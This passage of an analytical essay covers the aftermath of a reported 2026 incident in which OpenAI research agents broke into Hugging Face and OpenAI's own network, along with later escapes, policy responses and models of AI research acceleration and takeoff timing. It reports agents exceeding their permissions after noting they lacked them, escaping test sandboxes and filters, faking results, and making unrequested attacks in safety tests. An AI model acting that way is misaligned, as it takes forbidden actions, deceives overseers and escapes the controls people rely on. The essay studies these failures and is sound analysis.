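Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic breaches, and the Press Trust of India reported the September escape. The Anthropic case is more worrying for anyone who relies on failures being visible, because about three months passed between the first events and their disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so the July attack may have encouraged it.

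METR also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute and Irregular as separate from its own. By late July METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

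### What people did, counted in days

Companies acted within weeks, but by early October governments had added no binding rule in response. Intervals in the table start from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Date | Day | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 5 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Statement |
| 25 July | 9 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | Voluntary measure |
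| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary measure |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Voluntary measure |
| 9 September | 55 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | Statement |
| 12 September | 58 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress and promises to admit outside evaluators | Statement and voluntary commitment |
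| 25 September | 71 | OpenAI has announced a second, broader pause | Voluntary measure |
| 29 September | 75 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary measure |
| 5 October | 81 | New York City Council holds a hearing on AI risk | Inquiry |
| 1 January 2027 | 169 | New York State's RAISE Act takes effect | Binding rule, begun before the attack |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 3 September, 49 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

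OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to the attack and partly to what Astra could do, and it said that many of its alignment methods had been in development well before July. So even the two weeks were only partly a response to the warning.

OpenAI also promised to isolate its experiments better and to monitor its agents' written reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It claims its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so it should be good at detecting this one.

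Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but NDTV Profit noted that it is not legally enforceable. President Trump had said three days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so the accord was not really an agreement to slow down.

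Several official steps had begun before the break-in or before anyone knew its cause. New York had settled the terms of the RAISE Act by April, with developers due to start registering in November. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the big AI companies was already under way when OpenAI admitted its role. An official confirmed that inquiry on 30 September. In Europe, a law that took effect on 27 July postponed some duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later. Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September in direct response to the break-in, but it does not by itself restrain anyone.

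The national accord took 75 days, which is quick compared with the historical cases, but it was not binding, unlike the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If only binding rules count as action, the action time $a$ had not ended by October.

### Why a warning might change little

A December 2025 model of the race to advanced AI gives one reason for pessimism. In the model, everyone shares the losses from a disaster, so those losses do not affect any competitor's decision.

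A simplified version shows how. Suppose two developers are racing. The winner gains $V$ and the loser gets $L$. There is a probability $q$ of a disaster that costs each of them $D$, whoever wins. If one developer assumes that the other will go ahead regardless, and that joining the race gives it an even chance of winning, its expected results are

$$\text{race} = \frac{V+L}{2} - qD, \qquad \text{stand aside} = L - qD.$$

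The disaster term cancels, so the difference is $(V-L)/2$. With $V=100$, $L=20$, $D=1{,}000$ and $q=10\%$, racing gives −40 and standing aside gives −80. A warning that raises $q$ to 20% lowers these to −140 and −180. Both developers now expect a much worse future, but racing is still better by 40, so neither has a reason to stop.

The result depends on strong assumptions. If the developer that causes the disaster pays an extra private cost $C$, racing loses its advantage once

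$$\frac{qC}{2} > \frac{V-L}{2}.$$

With $q$ at 20%, that requires a private loss of more than 400. Standing aside may also make the disaster less likely, for example by giving the rival time to be careful. If it lowers $q$ from 20% to 15%, it reduces the expected loss by 50, which is more than the 40 gained by racing.

Both exceptions seem to have mattered in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into its own network as well as Hugging Face's, and the company had to delay training, rebuild servers and answer to a senator. These consequences alone may explain a two-week pause, even if fear of catastrophe played no part. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI pledged to match it, so at least these two rivals did not assume that the other would go ahead regardless. But one other serious competitor is enough to sustain a race, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide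 slowdown was unnecessary.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that society will respond well even to a clear warning. OpenAI did better than the book's online companion predicts. It looked for causes, published several, and said the attack showed how capable its agents had become, rather than blaming their weakness. But nothing on the list above comes close to the halt that MIRI wants.

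Outsiders also learned less about the causes than they needed to. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It could do neither here, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR also admits some concern that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. A warning is a fragile basis for restraint if outsiders can study it only with the permission of the company that caused it.

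Other news could also draw attention away from a warning. The July attack competed with dozens of smaller incidents and a new model every few weeks, and some readers of METR's report complained that most newspapers gave it only brief stories. The September polls suggest that AI researchers' warnings that month contributed a good deal to public fear. OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord both came in late September, after those warnings and the new escape on 20 September. The accord also followed a summit between the United States and China. The break-in may have made both steps easier, but it is hard to show that it caused either.

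### Reckless engineering and its repairs

OpenAI's own account considerably supports Newport's explanation that the company built something reckless and contained it badly. OpenAI trained a model to be persistent, gave it impossible tasks, removed its safeguards and connected thousands of copies to one server with a shared password. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar view from a computer security perspective. It says that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and keeping credentials short-lived, and that the attacker's speed and autonomy are what is new.

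Newport's explanation is right about the containment, but it does not explain why agents wrote that they lacked permission and then carried on. OpenAI's training had rewarded that sort of conduct, so the behaviour was also a product of engineering. Newport's account and the misalignment account describe different parts of the same mistake.

They differ more over the remedy. Better containment may not be enough. OpenAI published its plan to improve containment on 26 August, and 25 days later an agent in a training run got past its internet filter. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the second, broader pause. The company caught this escape and made it public within five days, an improvement on the 55 days it took to understand the first one.

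The behaviour had not gone away. The Next Web reported that on 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published tests of an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3%. Astra, the newer model, was better at hacking, so its higher rate is not evidence that its goals were worse, but greater ability had clearly not stopped the behaviour.

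The best evidence that warnings can produce restraint came the same day. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The July agents had shown the same fault. OpenAI made the decision voluntarily and can reverse it at any time.

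## How long automated AI research could take to become rapid self-improvement

A developer can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would not by itself have stopped AI from speeding up OpenAI's research. How long people have to act on a warning depends on how large that speedup is and whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### How long a task AI can finish

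METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled people to do a set of self-contained software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $t$ is the human time and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

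In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon $h$ of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced member of staff might need much less time.

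METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving at work that a program can mark, but they were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

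The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

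Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the fast trend since then includes most of this easier range and may exaggerate how quickly models will improve at longer tasks.

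### From half a job to a month's work

With those cautions, the trend gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to go from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so this would take 3.4 doublings. That is about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, 13.5 months if it takes four months, or 22 months if it takes 196 days.

The other source of delay is the time models need to become more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives revised figures from METR's data file, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completes tasks of about 4.9 hours 50% of the time, but completes 80% of tasks only when they take about 49 minutes. If the ratio between these two horizons stayed the same, a model would need horizons six times as long to complete the 4.9-hour tasks 80% of the time. That would take 2.6 doublings, or about 10 months if horizons double every four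 months. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the same calculation gives 3.4 doublings, or about 13 months.

People often want more than 80%. On the Opus 4.5 curve, $b$ is about 0.77, and the horizon needed for 95% success on a task is

$$19^{1/b} \approx 45$$

times as long as the task itself. That takes 5.5 doublings, or 22 months. An agent could therefore go from doing half of a certain kind of job to doing it dependably over about two years, and its remaining failures would be public for much of that time. This supports Herd's expectation of a lengthy stage of useful but limited systems.

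Neither wait is an estimate of when rapid self-improvement would begin. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, whereas a researcher may spend much of a month deciding which question to ask. An agent that could do a month's programming in a day might also have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

The acceleration could also begin much earlier. A laboratory that gives agents a thousand two-hour jobs a week might speed up its research considerably before any agent can do a month-long job. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If AI does accelerate research, the doubling time will fall below four months before the horizon reaches 167 hours.

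### What the agents do at work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, reports how often OpenAI's coding agents finish real tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
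|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An intern who failed at two-thirds of one-day tasks would need a lot of help. But the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task the agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in those seven months. OpenAI warns that the tasks may not be comparable, because staff ask for different things as agents improve.

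Success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records should replace forecasts based on tests. He finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives roughly 9 hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. If the horizon on real work grew as fast as it does on METR's tests, growing 33-fold would take about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied.

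His evidence is a good reason not to convert a test score directly into an amount of research done. Hong (2026) provides further evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

But 80% success may be the wrong bar for AI research, because a researcher can often check an agent's work and discard what fails. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 91% of the time. Repetition helps less in practice. On METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate above about two-thirds. Even so, agents that are too unreliable to handle customer refunds may be very useful to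 people who can recognize a correct answer.

OpenAI's researchers act as if the agents are useful. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. The typical researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months.

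The same staff said people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training said all of the main ideas came from people. But one person who worked on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another person on that stage thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, though he was not at all sure he would stay better.

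### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less definite in a private version, where its central estimate was just under twofold and it considered a larger than twofold speedup plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

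METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

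The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is close to doubling it.

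There are several reasons to think the acceleration is smaller than it looks:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, where AI has improved most.
- The earlier period may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges.
- Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which can be easier than advancing the frontier.
- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

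OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, but far from double. The two rates cover different periods and perhaps different sets of models, but they are a reason not to assume that the whole industry has sped up as Anthropic has.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions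 to training on its own. METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because its researchers saw the removed evidence and had no obvious interest in exaggerating.

The speedup also surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

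Anthropic's staff thought their latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence because the estimates came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. Even if each person were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole would not make progress 12 times as fast.

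Suppose AI speeds up a share $x$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone. If the tasks have to follow one another, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-x)+x/s}.$$

A twelvefold gain ($s$ = 12) on 55% of the work ($x$ = 55%) would roughly double the company's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses this problem in programming. If researchers spend half their time on other work that they cannot skip, even instant, free code can at most double their output.

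The same arithmetic applies to the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure warrants some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the work Claude led took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35. The factor would be 2 if Claude led 50% of the work, and 10 if it led 90%.

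Most of the speedup comes when the last tasks are automated. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate. If that tenth is choosing which experiments to run, and it still needs people, research would go only ten times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. That would still be enough to compress years of progress into months.

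### When software improves the researchers

Once AI does nearly all the research, better software means better researchers, who then improve the software again. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth study whether each improvement in this loop makes the next one come sooner or later. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the researchers also become more numerous and capable.

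The outcome depends on how many times software doubles in effectiveness for each doubling of the total research ever done. Writers usually call this number $r$, but here it is $\rho$ to avoid confusion with the recognition time. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling software's effectiveness again takes as much new research as everyone has done so far. That is twice as much as the previous doubling took, but the improved software does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

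For other values, each software doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\rho}$. The amount of new research needed grows by the same factor from one doubling to the next, while the speed of research doubles. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/\rho}}{2} = 2^{1/\rho - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Above $\rho=1$ the doublings get shorter, and below it they get longer. The table assumes that the first takes three months.

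| $\rho$ | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 1.9 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 8.4 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as effective. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that better algorithms have recently cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by about a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, software effectiveness doubles every 7.6 months, and a 32-fold gain takes a little over three years. When $\rho$ is 0.8, the loop produces the same gain in less than two years, even though it is already slowing down.

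"Years of progress in months" is a loose standard. If it means two years of progress in six months, research has to move at four times its old speed, with a doubling every 1.9 months. With $\rho$ at 2, the loop passes that speed after about 5 months. With $\rho$ at 1.2, it takes about 10 months, and with $\rho$ at 1 or below, it never reaches that speed from a three-month start. A modest difference in $\rho$ can therefore determine whether rapid self-improvement happens.

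$\rho$ is hard to measure because it depends on how fast the total amount of research grows. At a factor of 3 a year, software doubles 1.6 times a year. If research also doubles once a year, $\rho$ is 1.6. If it doubles every six months, $\rho$ is 0.8. Research was already hard to measure, and AI agents make it harder. At OpenAI, the work agents did per researcher each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. If an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, the total work per researcher, including the researcher's own, rose 4.5-fold. If it is worth a tenth as much, the total rose only 1.5-fold. Overestimating the growth in research leads to underestimating $\rho$ and expecting a slower loop than the data justify.

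Estimates of $\rho$ from past data are also too high if they credit all algorithmic gains to researchers. Developers' computing power was growing over the same period, and some of the gains came from running more and larger experiments.

### Waiting for experiments

The loop depends on research speeding up in step with software. But a laboratory that gained a million brilliant AI researchers and no additional chips could not run a million large experiments at once, so the researchers would have to wait for computing time.

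Suppose that, because of the queue, each doubling of software raises the speed of research by only 41%, the square root of 2. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/\rho-1/2}$ times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if $\rho$ exceeds 2. Five doublings would take 15 months with $\rho$ at 2, 25 months at 1.2, 34 months at 1 and 55 months at 0.8. Nobody knows whether 41% is about right, but assuming it can double the estimated time or turn an acceleration into a slowdown, so limited computing power is a serious objection to the shortest estimates.

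AI researchers might get round it by choosing experiments better. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a simple model of how much this could help. A researcher recognises the best available idea with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share $q$ would work. The chance that the next experiment succeeds is

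$$\beta + (1-\beta)q.$$

If 1 idea in 10 would work, a researcher with $\beta$ at 10% succeeds 19% of the time. A researcher with perfect judgement always succeeds, and so needs about a fifth as many experiments. That is a big gain, but in this model more intelligence can't improve on it, because each experiment still takes just as long.

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also simulated researchers whose tests took 100 times as long, as tests in the physical world might. Even with perfect judgement, they needed 902 units of time to find everything, compared with 9.4 for those with quick digital tests. He accepts that this obstacle is much weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run can occupy a data centre for weeks. His argument is therefore stronger against AI inventing new factories in a week than against AI speeding up its own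 development. Researchers can also train small models in hours and learn from them, as long as the lessons carry over to large ones.

METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence that shortages of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the obstacles from the published report, so the public cannot judge the part that bears most directly on $\rho$.

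A more basic objection is that AI research may not form a self-improving loop at all. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model. He compares this to attempts to make life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Somebody still has to decide what the AI should improve, and he expects the major new ideas to keep coming from people.

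This fairly describes OpenAI in 2026, when its staff still supplied most of the main ideas. But self-improvement could be rapid even if it still depended on people. If a few hundred people supplied the ideas and agents did everything else ten times as fast, they could make years of progress in months. Klainerman's objection applies mainly to the later part of the loop, after people could no longer keep up.

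### Forecasts with different starting lines

Published estimates of how long takeoff would last range from minutes to years. Much of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people choose different events to mark the start and end of takeoff.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which Luuk quotes | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
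| Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, also in Luuk | Self-improvement passes a critical point | Superintelligence | Weeks or less |
| *AI 2027* | AI that outdoes the best programmers, in March 2027 | Superintelligence, by the end of 2027 | About 9 months |
| Todd's extrapolation, in thezvi | Anthropic's research in late 2026 | Nearly full automation of that research | About a year |
| OpenAI's target | The research intern, in September 2026 | An automated AI researcher, by March 2028 | 18 months |
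| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI does about as much research as humanity | A century of technological progress | Under 10 years |

OpenAI's 18 months and the 9 months in *AI 2027* could both be right, because they cover different periods, one ending near where the other begins. Byrnes's 0 to 2 years starts later still, when a new kind of AI first becomes clearly relevant, and he allows for years before that in which hardly anyone notices it.

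MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, give the longest period in the table but do not expect the change to be slow. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will start to grow at close to the AI rate. Their endpoint is a century of progress that includes technologies such as drugs and aircraft, which need slow physical tests, so the takeoff in AI itself could end long before that point.

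*AI 2027* has revised its estimates but, according to Naam, still predicts a very rapid transition fairly soon. He objects that the original scenario overestimated, by more than a factor of 100, the length of real tasks that AI could do reliably. However, thezvi considers METR's doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both can be right, because Naam is measuring how reliable an agent is by itself and METR is measuring how fast a whole company moves when people use such agents. Company speed matters more for the start of rapid self-improvement, while agent reliability matters more for how often the public sees AI fail. If both are right, research could accelerate a great deal while agents still made frequent, obvious mistakes.

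Slower forecasts mostly give dates instead of intervals. In February 2025, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. By July 2026, the typical forecast was October 2032. The system has to pass a two-hour conversation test and a robotics test, so it could arrive well after AI had taken over AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says AI agents may match people at research projects lasting months "in under a decade" if recent trends hold. It adds that, in some economic models, many years of progress would then take only months. The later dates are therefore consistent with a very short final stage.

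If Todd is right about the end of 2027 and the first software doubling after that takes three months, rapid self-improvement at four times the old speed would start around May 2028 with $\rho$ at 2, or around November 2028 with $\rho$ at 1.2. If $\rho$ were 1 or below, or if experiments held research back as much as in the example above, this loop would not produce rapid self-improvement. Continual learning could bring the dates forward by letting agents improve between releases. These dates are conditional guesses, and an error in any of the estimates would change them.

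### What outsiders can see

People outside the laboratories would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. As thezvi notes, the company's public models alone are consistent with progress that jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR could also see models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them had finished training between July and October 2026, and adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

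A delay in releasing models shortens the public's warning more when research is faster, because the same delay hides more progress. A model that finished training in July and was still private in early November was at least three months ahead of public models. At Anthropic's old pace, a three-month delay would have hidden three months of progress, but at twice that pace it hides six months' worth, and at four times that pace it would hide a year's worth. A government that waited for an alarming public model would therefore be responding to an increasingly outdated one, even if companies released their models as promptly as before.

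Limited AI systems may not fail visibly before rapid self-improvement. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a sensible precaution for the public, but if a company keeps using such a model for research, the precaution also widens the gap between the AI it uses internally and the AI available to the public. The same model can also do more inside a laboratory than outside. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies devote about 10,000 times as much computing power to their own AI as ordinary users have. That figure is very rough, but anyone who judged companies' internal AI by using a chatbot at home would underestimate it.

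Inspections help but take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. It published the review 113 days after that date, on 5 November, when Anthropic had already trained at least two newer models.

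Four months is a substantial part of the time governments or companies would need to respond, and it is longer than the 75 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the White House accord. OpenAI has called for a law requiring laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating their research. Such a law would help most if companies had to report on models when they finished training them, because by the time the models were released, they would already have helped to build their successors.
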